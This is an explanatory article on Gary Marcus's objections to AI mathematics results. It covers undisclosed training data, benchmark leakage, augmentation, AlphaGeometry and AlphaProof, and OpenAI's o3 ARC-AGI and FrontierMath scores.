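# Gary Marcus's objections to claims about AI mathematics, and the part played by undisclosed training data

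## Who is Gary Marcus, and what does he object to in reports of AI mathematics?

Gary Marcus (born 1970) is an American cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University (NYU), and a prominent critic of large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since December 2024, AI companies have announced many successes in mathematics. The early ones were high scores on difficult tests. By 2026 they included proofs that solved problems mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Marcus has called most of these results impressive, but he objects to what people infer from them, mainly because the developers disclose very little about how they trained their systems.

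Marcus objects to the inference that success in mathematics brings a system close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities. A program could get the same high score either because it reasons well about almost anything or because its developer gave it a vast amount of practice at the sort of mathematics being tested.

Marcus earned his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under the psychologist Steven Pinker, and later co-founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016. He has a theory of his own to defend, having argued for years that neural networks (systems that learn by adjusting many internal weights) need to work together with explicit symbols and rules. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra appeared to build symbolic models of puzzle environments, Marcus (2026) called the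 news "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*.

Marcus writes much of his criticism of AI mathematics with Ernest Davis, a professor of computer science at NYU who placed sixth in the USA Math Olympiad in high school. The two have published together since at least 2013, according to Davis's list *Writings for a general audience*. Three of their joint essays from 2025 discuss how AI systems perform at olympiad mathematics.

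### From past-tense verbs to multiplication

The objection is older than language models. In the early 1990s, Marcus and Pinker studied how children learn the English past tense. Irregular verbs often come in families that sound alike (sing and sang, ring and rang), so a learner can pick them up by similarity. But a speaker can add "-ed" to a new verb whatever it sounds like, and small children add it where it doesn't belong, as in "goed" and "breaked". Marcus and Pinker argued that children have something like an abstract rule for the regular ending, and that the neural networks of the day could handle the similarities but not the rule.

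Marcus widened the claim in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), which argues that a theory of the mind needs symbol manipulation as well as networks. The title refers to ordinary algebra, in which x + y works for any x and y, including numbers nobody has added before. In machine learning, to generalize is to succeed on tasks that differ from the ones in training. The claim in these terms is that networks generalize better "within distribution", on cases that resemble their training examples, than outside it. In *o3, AGI, the art of the demo* (December 2024), Marcus dated his first discussion of the problem to 26 years earlier and saw no sign that anyone had solved it.

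Marcus's *Math is hard*, a post from October 2023, discusses MathGLM, a language model with 2 billion parameters trained on 50 million arithmetic records. Multiplication is a good test for such a model because the rule is exact and there are endless new problems. MathGLM got 85.16 percent of five-digit multiplication problems right, compared with 5.43 percent for ChatGPT, but its accuracy fell steadily as the numbers grew longer and training examples became scarcer. A calculator would have scored 100 percent at every length, because its program contains the algorithm. Marcus concluded that MathGLM was generalizing by similarity to its training examples and had not learned an algorithm for multiplication.

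Falling accuracy is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a model that followed the right procedure but made occasional mistakes would also get worse on longer problems. If it made a mistake at each step with probability p, independently of the other steps, its chance of a correct answer after n steps would be (1 − p)^n. With p at 1 percent, that is about 95 percent for 5 steps and about 60 percent for 50.

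Later work is also evidence against the word "never". An account from the University of Chicago describes a small two-layer network that failed completely at multiplication under standard training, then reached 99 percent accuracy once researchers added one training signal. Inside the network, they found a structure for storing and retrieving partial products, which can fairly be described as part of an algorithm. This weakens Marcus's 2023 claim but lends some support to his current one, because the same network failed or succeeded depending on how researchers trained it, and he wants developers to publish that information.

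He could examine MathGLM this way only because its makers had described their training data and reported accuracy separately for problems of different sizes. Outsiders mostly lack both kinds of information about the systems that OpenAI and its rivals have announced since.

### How developers train and test a model

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge and varied collection of writing. Post-training is more targeted and often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Training data is everything the model learns from in both stages.

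Google DeepMind revealed a little about its post-training in July 2025, when a version of its Gemini Deep Think system reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for the world's best high school mathematicians. Davis and Marcus (2025), in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, quoted a short passage from the company's blog and remarked that it was pretty much all anyone knew. DeepMind had trained the system further with new reinforcement learning techniques that could use more problem-solving and theorem-proving data. It had also given the system a curated collection of good solutions and added some tips on IMO problems to its instructions. The tips don't count as training, because instructions don't change the model, but they did prepare the system for this particular contest.

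A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that people use to score and compare models. Many benchmarks are public, so their problems can end up in training data, and developers acknowledge that this distorts scores. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, after finding evidence that models which had seen the problems in training were more likely to succeed. The usual protection is a held-out set of test problems, which the benchmark's owners keep from the developer so that nobody can train a model on them.

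The proofs of 2026 involve Lean, a programming language and proof checker. A person or a model writes out a proof in Lean in complete detail, and the checker verifies every step. Lean proofs can use mathlib, a shared library of more than two million lines of mathematics already in this form. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, writes that such a check establishes that the code proves the formal statement but does not explain the proof. The check also gives no information about how the model that wrote the code was trained. It can therefore remove all reasonable doubt about a theorem without answering Marcus's question about training data.

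### The argument in three steps

Marcus set out the present form of his argument on October 7, 2026, the day after OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results from an internal model (one that the company had used and reported on but not made available). It runs like this:

1. A result may rest on training data that someone shaped for that kind of problem.
2. Outsiders cannot tell whether it does unless the developer discloses the training.
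3. So the result alone does not show general ability.

The first step is easier to believe of mathematics than of most subjects. Formal mathematics is a verifiable domain, meaning that a program can check whether an answer is right, so a developer can produce practice material in bulk and discard whatever fails the check. For the second step, Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, listed what OpenAI had not disclosed: the procedure, the architecture, whether the model wrote each proof in one go or by repeated attempts, the failure rate, and any details of the training, post-training or data augmentation (making new training examples by varying or extending existing ones).

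Marcus concluded that the system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI", or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data (training examples that a program or model generates) "with no generality whatsoever". He wrote that OpenAI's report gave readers almost no way to tell which.

It may help to put this in terms of odds. Let G be the hypothesis that a system is broadly capable, N the hypothesis that it is good only at the kind of problem its developer prepared it for, and R the result. Then

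P(G | R) / P(N | R) = [P(R | G) / P(R | N)] × [P(G) / P(N)]

Marcus never writes it this way, but his position amounts to saying that while the training is secret, outsiders can't estimate P(R | N), the chance that narrow preparation would have produced the result. Without that estimate, they can't know how much the result should change their views. This seems right for scores on public benchmarks, which narrow preparation can plainly raise. It is less obvious for a problem no human had solved, because there was no solution to copy. Practice on similar problems might still have contributed a lot to the result, and how much it contributed is the central question in the later disputes.

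The second step as stated is too strong. Outsiders can learn something about a system without seeing its training data, for example by giving it problems written after the training ended, and Davis and Marcus have used such a test themselves. The third step supports suspending judgment, but Marcus sometimes goes further. In December 2024 he took OpenAI's decision not to call its new model GPT-5 as a strong hint that the model's scope was limited. After the Riemann hypothesis was solved in November 2026, he called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) and likened it to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, a special-purpose feat that in his view generalized to little else. Both are positive claims that the systems are narrow, which missing information cannot establish.

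### Leakage, augmentation and missing information

Marcus has made three distinct complaints about training at different times, and readers (including some of his supporters) tend to run them together.

Leakage is the presence of test problems, their answers or close copies in the training data. *Reports of LLMs mastering math have been greatly exaggerated* (Davis and Marcus, 2025) discusses a test that almost ruled it out. Researchers gave the problems of the 2025 USA Math Olympiad to six leading models within hours of the contest's end, and no model scored above 5 percent. The implication is that leakage had inflated earlier scores, but the essay does not establish this. Low scores on new problems point to leakage only when compared with high scores on old problems of the same kind and difficulty, and Davis and Marcus do not make that comparison. They do not name any company as having trained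 on test answers, though a reader talks of companies cheating in a blurb above the essay. Davis and Marcus were more troubled that the models presented wrong proofs with complete confidence.

Augmentation aimed at a test is harder to rule out, since a developer who knows roughly what a test looks like can generate similar problems without seeing the real ones. Marcus raised this the day after OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI had not told viewers what it trained o3 on, and he conjectured that the model "may work" where massive augmentation is possible and not elsewhere. By January 2025 there was a controversy over OpenAI's access to material from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. In Fortune (2025), Marcus called on the company to disclose how far it had trained "directly or indirectly" on that material and how far it had used augmentation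 on it.

In the same interview, Marcus called the public presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and said that OpenAI had deliberately structured it to seem closer to AGI than it was. This accusation concerns the company's honesty in presenting the result, not what was in the training data. He had been more measured in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread* about the other headline score, on a set of visual puzzles. He accepted that OpenAI had followed the test's rules in training on public examples, but complained that the video left many viewers thinking the model had not trained on any examples. By April 2025 his tone had hardened again, and in *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate* he described his trust in the company as "extremely low".

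The complaint about missing information is the easiest to check, because one need only look at what the developer has published, and it doesn't involve accusing anyone of cheating. Davis and Marcus made it at length after the 2025 IMO, where systems from DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42. Neither company had explained why its system did so much better than earlier ones, so they argued that there was little reason to assume the unknown techniques would work on any other kind of problem. They wanted to know how the developers had trained the systems, whether the gain in mathematics had made them worse at other tasks, how much each problem cost to solve, and what the systems had produced on the sixth problem, which both got wrong. Others shared part of the complaint. The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on any self-reported competition result whose methodology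 the company had not disclosed beforehand, though he was concerned more with the test conditions than with the training. In August 2026 Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that mathematicians were also unhappy with how OpenAI made its announcements.

In the IMO essay, Davis and Marcus also dismissed as "pure fantasy" a prediction by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that AI would produce world-class mathematicians within a year. Their dismissal looks worse in hindsight, because ten months later an internal OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, Marcus called that result "clearly impressive" but still advised skepticism. His request for disclosure never depended on the forecast, and he repeated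 the request in September and October 2026. By then disclosure was central to his case, and he had mostly dropped the accusations of the o3 period.

The table lists some of the main announcements and tests in the dispute, with the kind of problem each involved.

| Date | Case | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI demonstrates o3, with record scores on FrontierMath and the ARC-AGI puzzles | Benchmark |
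| March 2025 | Six leading models score 5 percent or less on the USA Math Olympiad | New contest problems |
| July 2025 | Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reach gold-medal scores at the IMO | New contest problems |
| May 2026 | An internal OpenAI model disproves Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Open problem |
| August 2026 | OpenAI announces ten results from its Astra model | Open problems |
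| October 2026 | OpenAI releases 377 results from an internal model | New research results |
| November 2026 | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proves the Riemann hypothesis with Claude | Open problem |

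## How can training data raise a mathematics score?

Training can raise a model's score on a mathematics test in at least four ways. The test problems can leak into the training data. The developer can also train the model on the practice problems that many benchmarks publish alongside the test, create variants of the kinds of problem it expects, or have the model practise on machine-made problems while a program checks the answers. The model may learn the answer to one problem, a template that fits problems of one form, or a method that works on many forms. The score often looks the same in all these cases, and Marcus's doubts depend on that.

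*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GSM8K, a benchmark of about 8,500 school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. The table paraphrases that problem and adds five variants to illustrate the difference.

| Variant | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | James sends a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week. How many pages does he write in a year? | 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624 |
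| Reworded | Two friends each hear from James twice a week, and every letter fills three pages. How many pages is that in a year? | 624 |
| Renumbered | James sends a five-page letter to each of four friends three times a week. How many pages does he write in a year? | 5 × 4 × 3 × 52 = 3,120 |
| New story | A gardener empties six cans of water on each of four flower beds three times a week. How many cans is that in a year? | 6 × 4 × 3 × 52 = 3,744 |
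| Inverted | James writes 624 pages a year, in letters of equal length to two friends twice a week. How long is each letter? | 624 ÷ (2 × 2 × 52) = 3 |
| Extra condition | As in the original, but James loses touch with one friend halfway through the year. | 12 × 26 + 6 × 26 = 468 |

A model that has memorized "624" gets the original problem right, and perhaps the reworded version if it recognizes the story. A model that has learned the template "multiply the three numbers, then multiply by 52" also gets the renumbered problem and the gardener problem right, but it fails on the last two rows. A model that can work out how many pages James writes in a given week should get all six right, but it scores no higher than the other two on the original problem.

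*ReverseMath* (2026) looks for this difference using pairs like the original and the inverted problem, which share a story but ask for different quantities. But a developer can put inverted problems into the training data too, and the model may then simply learn a second template. With enough templates, it becomes hard to say how the collection differs from a method, at least in school arithmetic.

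### Leaked test problems

When test problems leak along with their answers, the model can learn the answers. Let c be the share of the test that has leaked, m the model's accuracy on the leaked problems, and a its accuracy on the rest. Then

observed score = c × m + (1 − c) × a

With c = 0.2, m = 0.95 and a = 0.4, the score is 0.19 + 0.32 = 0.51, or 51 percent, although the model can solve only 40 percent of the problems it hasn't seen. The inflation is c × (m − a), here 11 points, so a leak helps a weak model most. If the model could solve 90 percent of unseen problems, the same leak would add one point.

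The 40 percent is a fair estimate of the clean score only if the leaked problems are about as hard as the others. Suppose they are much harder, and the model would have solved just 10 percent of them without the leak. Its clean score on the whole test would be 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 34 percent, so the 40 percent estimate would be six points too high. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, found this bias when they simulated leaks, using pairs of models whose training differed only in whether it included test problems. Dropping the leaked problems recovered the clean score when the leaks were random, but when hard problems had leaked, the researchers also needed an estimate of how the model would have done on them without the leak.

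The formula has other limits. Outsiders see only the observed score, not the three quantities behind it, and 51 percent is just as consistent with a = 0.51 and no leak. The accuracy m also varies with how often each problem appeared in training. Finally, the formula attributes the whole effect of training to the leaked share and counts a as clean, even though practice on similar problems raises a.

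Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured the effect of repetition. They trained small models (34 million to 344 million parameters) from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. With 10 copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as with none. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the maximum. Accuracy fell to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, and also when they changed the numbers but kept the words, so these models had memorized text and learned no mathematics that the test could detect. Models this small can hardly do competition mathematics at all, so the result may not apply to a large model that has memorized a problem but could also have solved it.

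Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a well-known case among models in actual use. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60 percent of each problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, and had them continue the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing 40 percent exactly for 54.6 percent of the problems and answered 53.6 percent correctly without seeing the full question. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On problems from a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, too recent for Qwen2.5 to have trained on, the Qwen model completed none exactly and answered 2 percent correctly.

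That contrast is hard to explain without leakage. It is less clear how much the leak inflated Qwen's score, because the experiment gives only a rough idea of c and no estimate of how Qwen would have done on the same problems without the leak. Qwen also outperformed Llama on fresh arithmetic, so at least some of its ability was real.

The newest comparable study, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), applied a stricter test to four open base models (models straight from pretraining). The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test problem as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete problem and its reference answer, neither of which was in the input. On GSM8K, the leaked share was 0.8 percent for DeepSeek's model, 4.4 percent for Xiaomi's, 5.1 percent for Tencent's and 80.1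 percent for Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base. None of the four recited any of MATH-500.

The researchers then rescored the models, marking every leaked problem as wrong. ERNIE's score on GSM8K fell from 91.21 to 17.21 percent, and its average over 20 benchmarks went from the highest of the four to the lowest. This is a worst case, since it assumes that ERNIE would have failed every leaked problem. The formula gives a very different picture:

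- The remaining 17.21 points come from the 19.9 percent of problems that did not count as leaked, so a is 17.21 / 19.9, or about 86 percent.
- The lost 74 points come from the leaked 80.1 percent, so m is about 92 percent.

If the two groups were equally hard and ERNIE had never seen the problems it didn't recite, its score without the leak would be about 86 percent, and the leak would have added only about 5 points. The second assumption is doubtful because a model can memorize a problem without reciting it, so the leak could have added much more. The evidence of a leak is very strong, but the leak's effect on the score could be anywhere from small to enormous.

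Smaller models show similar signs of contamination. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports a contamination score of 78.1 percent on GSM8K for Falcon3-3B-Instruct, against 1.3 percent for the comparison model, Pythia-1.4B. The signal disappeared on a version of GSM8K that kept the wording but redefined the arithmetic operators, which suggests the models had memorized the specific text.

Leakage may matter less when a model has to write a proof. *QEDBENCH* (2026) is a benchmark of 272 university-level proof problems. An AI-assisted search found online solutions to 88 of them and none for another 126. Pass rates were 1.1 percentage points higher on the problems with online solutions, and no model showed a statistically significant gap. This comparison is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that success reflects "genuine mathematical deduction", because the two groups may differ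 in difficulty and a solution can be online without being in the training data. Still, a large effect from memorized solutions would probably have been visible.

### Practice on public examples

Many benchmarks have a public training set as well as a test set, and the rules often let developers train on it, as OpenAI did with the public ARC-AGI puzzles before it tested o3. A model can learn from the training set what the questions look like, how to set out the answer and which operations usually work, though not the test answers themselves. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) illustrates this with two imaginary models. One has seen three problems in the style of GSM8K and may have to reason its way through the fourth. The other has seen 10,000 and may solve the next by doing little more than completing a familiar pattern.

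The score then accurately measures how well the model solves problems in the style of GSM8K. It can mislead people who use it to predict how the model would handle unfamiliar problems, and it is unfair to compare it with the score of a model that had no such practice.

One way to check is to write a new test that matches the old one. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI built GSM1k, a private set of 1,205 problems that people wrote without language models. The researchers matched it to GSM8K on the estimated number of steps and the size of the answers. When they showed people one new problem among four old ones, the people picked it out 21.83 percent of the time, barely better than the 20 percent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems or 4.07 old ones, so the new set was probably no harder.

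The worst models scored about 8 percent lower on the new set, and the Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every size. But the strongest models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, which dropped by 6 percent, solved more than half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the explanation that strong models had learned to reason at this level whether or not they had seen the test. They point to Mistral Large, the only model in its family without a drop, and think it unlikely that Mistral had cleaned the training data for that model alone. Their explanation also fits the formula, in which a leak adds almost nothing once a is close to m.

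Leakage did not seem to explain the whole gap in the weaker models either. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger gaps, which suggests partial memorization. But Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest gaps even though it assigned that text a relatively low probability. Its developers trained it with a second model that scored its reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this process passed on information about GSM8K solutions. They also suggest that some developers collect training data resembling a benchmark, or release whichever version of a model scores best on it.

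These results, now more than two years old, are evidence against the simplest suspicion about strong models, that they were reciting answers to school problems. They are much weaker evidence against the suspicion that a developer had trained its model heavily on school word problems in general. GSM1k's writers worked from GSM8K examples and aimed for the same style, so such training would have raised scores on both tests.

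### Augmentation

A developer that wants more practice material than the public examples provide can vary existing problems, as in the table above, or ask another model to write similar ones. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls optimizing towards a benchmark in this way "benchmaxxing" and distinguishes it from leakage. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that even after a developer removes exact copies of the test problems, the training data may contain paraphrases, fragments of solutions and synthetic problems that still give clues to the answers.

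The variety of the new problems heavily affects what the model learns, and their number is a poor guide to their variety. In *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, Davis (2024) criticized an experiment in which four researchers generated word problems with a program and trained a small model on them from scratch. The model got 99 percent of similar problems right. It also solved problems with 21 arithmetic operations after training on problems with 15. The researchers called their dataset "highly diverse" and calculated that the 21-operation problems had at least 90 trillion solution templates.

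Davis replied that 90 trillion is a small number for such long problems. Its 21st root is less than 5, so fewer than five choices per operation are enough to reach it. Every sentence in the problems also followed the same pattern ("The number of each X's Y equals ..."). He considered the longer problems new only in a technical sense, because nothing but the length had changed.

Davis is right about the diversity, but he may be too dismissive of the result. Marcus treated MathGLM's falling accuracy on longer multiplications as evidence that it had not learned an algorithm. By that standard, a model's success on problems longer than any in its training is some evidence that it has learned an algorithm, even if that algorithm works only on a very narrow class of problems.

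Programming results give a rough indication of how much benchmark-specific training can inflate a score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares results on 89 coding tasks with results on altered versions of the same tasks. On the altered tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 75.8 to 62.5 percent. Some of that drop could be because the altered tasks are harder.

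### Reinforcement learning with checked answers

Here a program can both generate the problems and score the model's attempts, so nobody has to supply worked solutions. Because the model has to work out the answers itself, it seems more likely to learn a method than it would by copying solutions.

Wu and colleagues tried this with random arithmetic expressions generated after Qwen2.5's release. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of a given length and tested it on another 300. With accurate scoring, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the original model's best of 16 attempts. With random scoring, it made no reliable progress, and when the researchers rewarded wrong answers, its performance collapsed. Llama 3.1 8B never beat its own best of 16, even with accurate scoring, so the starting model mattered as well as the training.

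On MATH-500, by contrast, random scoring raised Qwen's accuracy noticeably. Random scores carry no information about which answers are right, so the model can't have learned mathematics from them. Wu and colleagues concluded that the training had helped Qwen retrieve answers it had already memorized. A developer who saw only the rising score could easily mistake better recall for new skill.

The improvement on fresh arithmetic looks like real skill, though only at expressions of the kind the model had practised. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) gives some evidence of wider benefit within one subject. After practising on entirely synthetic physics tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model gained 5.6 and 5.9 points on two sets of problems adapted from public sources, and 5.7 points on a private set that people had written. If leaked text had driven the improvement,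 the gains on the public sets should have been larger than the gain on the private one.

Synthetic problems can still be contaminated. The same paper warns of an indirect leak, in which the model that writes the practice problems has memorized public ones and passes their content on.

### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

Google DeepMind has described its training methods for two mathematical systems in some detail. The first, AlphaGeometry, combines a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that applies fixed rules of geometry. Very few human proofs in geometry exist in a form that a computer can check, so Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, generated their own:

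1. A program sampled nearly a billion random sets of starting conditions, such as a triangle with certain extra points and lines.
2. The symbolic engine deduced every fact it could from each set.
3. For each fact, the program worked backwards to find the conditions and steps needed to prove it. The result was a theorem with a proof.
4. Where a proof needed a point that the theorem itself did not mention, the program marked that point as an auxiliary construction.

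This produced more than 100 million distinct theorems, about 9 percent of which needed auxiliary constructions. Such constructions are the hard part of olympiad geometry, because there are endless points to add to a diagram and the engine cannot choose among them. The language model learned to suggest constructions. For instance, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, it proposes the midpoint of the third side, and the engine can then finish the proof.

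AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past IMOs. The best earlier method solved 10, and AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine solved 14 without the language model. Trinh and colleagues found none of the 30 test problems among the synthetic theorems, and they trained the language model from scratch, so it could not have learned the solutions from earlier pretraining. This is good evidence that augmentation can produce a real ability without leakage.

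The successor, AlphaGeometry2, solved 42 of the 50 problems that DeepMind made from the IMO's geometry questions of 2000 to 2024. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) report in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that they used about 300 million synthetic theorems and again started from random diagrams, which they say "eliminates the risk of data contamination". That claim is reasonable for the synthetic theorems but less secure for the whole system, because some of its language models began as versions of Gemini already trained on mathematics, which could have included published IMO solutions.

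DeepMind had also extended the system's formal language so that it could express 88 percent of IMO geometry problems, up from 66 percent. This was not improper, but it means the score measures how well a system built for IMO geometry performs.

AlphaProof handles other kinds of olympiad problem and works in Lean. Google DeepMind outlined the method in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) and published a fuller account in Nature in November 2025. A Gemini model translated around one million problems from ordinary language into formal statements. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or disproof of each statement and trained on every proof that Lean verified, which prepared it for harder problems. It worked through millions of statements in the weeks before the 2024 IMO.

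AlphaProof also kept training during the contest. It generated variations of the contest problems and practised on them until it found a full solution to the original. It solved three problems this way, including the hardest of the year, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

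This augmentation is aimed about as closely at the test as it can be. Yet the problems were new, AlphaProof had no solutions to copy, and Lean checked the proofs of the original problems, so the practice casts no doubt on the results. However, the 28 points measure the performance of a system that can keep training on the problem it is trying to solve, and the same model without that extra training might have scored much lower. Some of the solutions took up to three days, whereas human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

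### Why Marcus and Davis praised these systems

Marcus has attacked many AI announcements, but in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024), he called DeepMind's report "one of the few AI reports I have liked lately". He liked the systems mainly because they are hybrids, in which a neural network proposes steps and a symbolic program checks them. He also approved of their synthetic data. He and the AI researcher Doug Lenat had recommended using symbolic systems as a source of truth for training language models, and he thought DeepMind was doing much the same.

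Marcus's main complaint was that people had translated the contest problems into formal notation by hand, which he called "a kind of cheat on the input". DeepMind later tried to automate this step for AlphaGeometry2, and Chervonyi and colleagues report that Gemini correctly translated 33 of the 44 problems that the system's language could express.

In their essay *AlphaGeometry2*, Davis and Marcus (2025) called the system "a very impressive accomplishment" and welcomed its design, which combines many specialized modules. They also wrote that its language can't express many geometry problems that a good high school student would find easy, because those problems involve concepts that never come up at the IMO. They warned against taking a strong result on a narrow benchmark as evidence that the system understands geometry.

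These systems supported Marcus's own theory. Belle and Marcus's *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* later made the scholarly case for hybrids and argued that making models bigger is not enough. Marcus's praise for AlphaGeometry also shows that he has no general objection to synthetic data or to training aimed at a particular kind of problem, because DeepMind had built the system for one contest and trained it on an enormous quantity of synthetic data.

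Marcus was right not to object to augmentation, because it supplies examples where human ones are scarce, and someone who needs a geometry proof has no reason to care that the system learned from random diagrams. The method becomes a problem when people treat the score as evidence of a wider ability, because they then need to know what range of problems the system trained on. Davis and Marcus could work that out for AlphaGeometry2 because DeepMind had published the system's formal language and explained how it generated the theorems.

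## Did OpenAI's o3 scores of December 2024 depend on undisclosed data?

Two scores drew most of the attention when OpenAI presented its o3 model in a live broadcast on December 20, 2024. On a private set of ARC-AGI puzzles, o3 scored 75.7 percent, or 87.5 percent when it used far more computing power. On FrontierMath, it solved a little over 25 percent of the problems, while no earlier model had passed 2 percent.

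The ARC-AGI and FrontierMath cases are quite different, though people often describe them as one scandal. OpenAI had trained o3 on public ARC-AGI puzzles, which the rules allowed, and nobody measured how much this helped. OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath and could see most of the answers, which the public learned only later. Nobody has produced evidence that the company trained on those answers.

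### The ARC-AGI puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. Each one shows a few pairs of small colored grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, so memorizing old answers shouldn't help much with new ones. Most of the puzzles are easy for people, but OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

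ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, publishes a training set of 400 puzzles for developers to use as they like, and another 400 for evaluation. It keeps 100 more unpublished but calls them semi-private, because testing a company's model means sending the puzzles to the company's servers. ARC Prize had already tested earlier OpenAI models on these puzzles, so OpenAI could in principle have kept the questions (though not the answers), but there is no sign that it did.

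ARC Prize ran o3 on both evaluation sets, at two levels of computing that OpenAI chose:

| Puzzles | 6 attempts per puzzle | 1,024 attempts per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100) | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Public evaluation (400) | 82.8% | 91.5% |

The public puzzles had been available for years. If o3 had mostly been recalling answers, it should have done far better on them than on the unpublished ones. It scored 7 points higher on the public puzzles with 6 attempts and 4 points higher with 1,024. Chance could easily produce gaps of that size when one of the sets has only 100 puzzles. So leaked answers probably explain little of the score, unless the unpublished puzzles were much easier.

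ARC Prize reported that OpenAI had trained the tested version of o3 on 75 percent of the public ARC training set, about 300 puzzles, and had shared no further details. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not tell how much of the performance came from the ARC data.

The table also shows how much a score can change when the training stays the same. On the semi-private puzzles, each attempt used about 56,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at both levels, so the extra computing went into making more attempts. The extra attempts raised the score by almost 12 points and the cost per puzzle from $26 to $4,560, at the prices ARC Prize later applied, whereas a person would solve one for about $5.

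### What Marcus objected to in the broadcast

Marcus thought the broadcast had not made clear to viewers that o3 had been trained on public puzzles. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, added to the confusion with a remark that Marcus took to mean the company had not targeted the test. The remark was so unclear that other listeners transcribed it in different ways.

Chollet answered that the public set is meant for training, and Marcus did not dispute that. An OpenAI researcher added that the company had used the same, fully general model for all of its o3 tests. The researcher said that the ARC puzzles were a tiny fraction of the training data and that OpenAI had done no extra ARC training on the final version.

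If that is right, o3 was not a special puzzle-solving model, which counts against Marcus's suspicion of narrowness. But a tiny share of the data can still have a large effect. Wu and colleagues substantially improved Qwen2.5's arithmetic with only 700 practice problems. Three hundred puzzles might have taught o3 the format and the kinds of rule to expect, or added almost nothing to what it could already do.

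This is why Marcus's best complaint was that OpenAI hadn't tested a version of o3 that wasn't trained on the 300 puzzles. He credited the idea for this test to the scientist Adan Becerra and noted that Chollet had publicly agreed with it. Comparing o3 with and without that training, using the same amount of computing, would have given a direct estimate of the puzzles' effect. Marcus also thought that only the version without the training could be fairly compared with people, who don't need hundreds of examples.

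Marcus also objected that OpenAI's and Chollet's graphs left out a system from Jacob Andreas's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which scored about halfway between o3 and its predecessor, o1. The omission made o3's lead over the whole field look bigger than it was. This seems a fair criticism of the graphs, though not of everything ARC Prize published that day. In its announcement, ARC Prize reported that a large ensemble of low-compute programs from its own competition could score 81 percent on another private set of puzzles.

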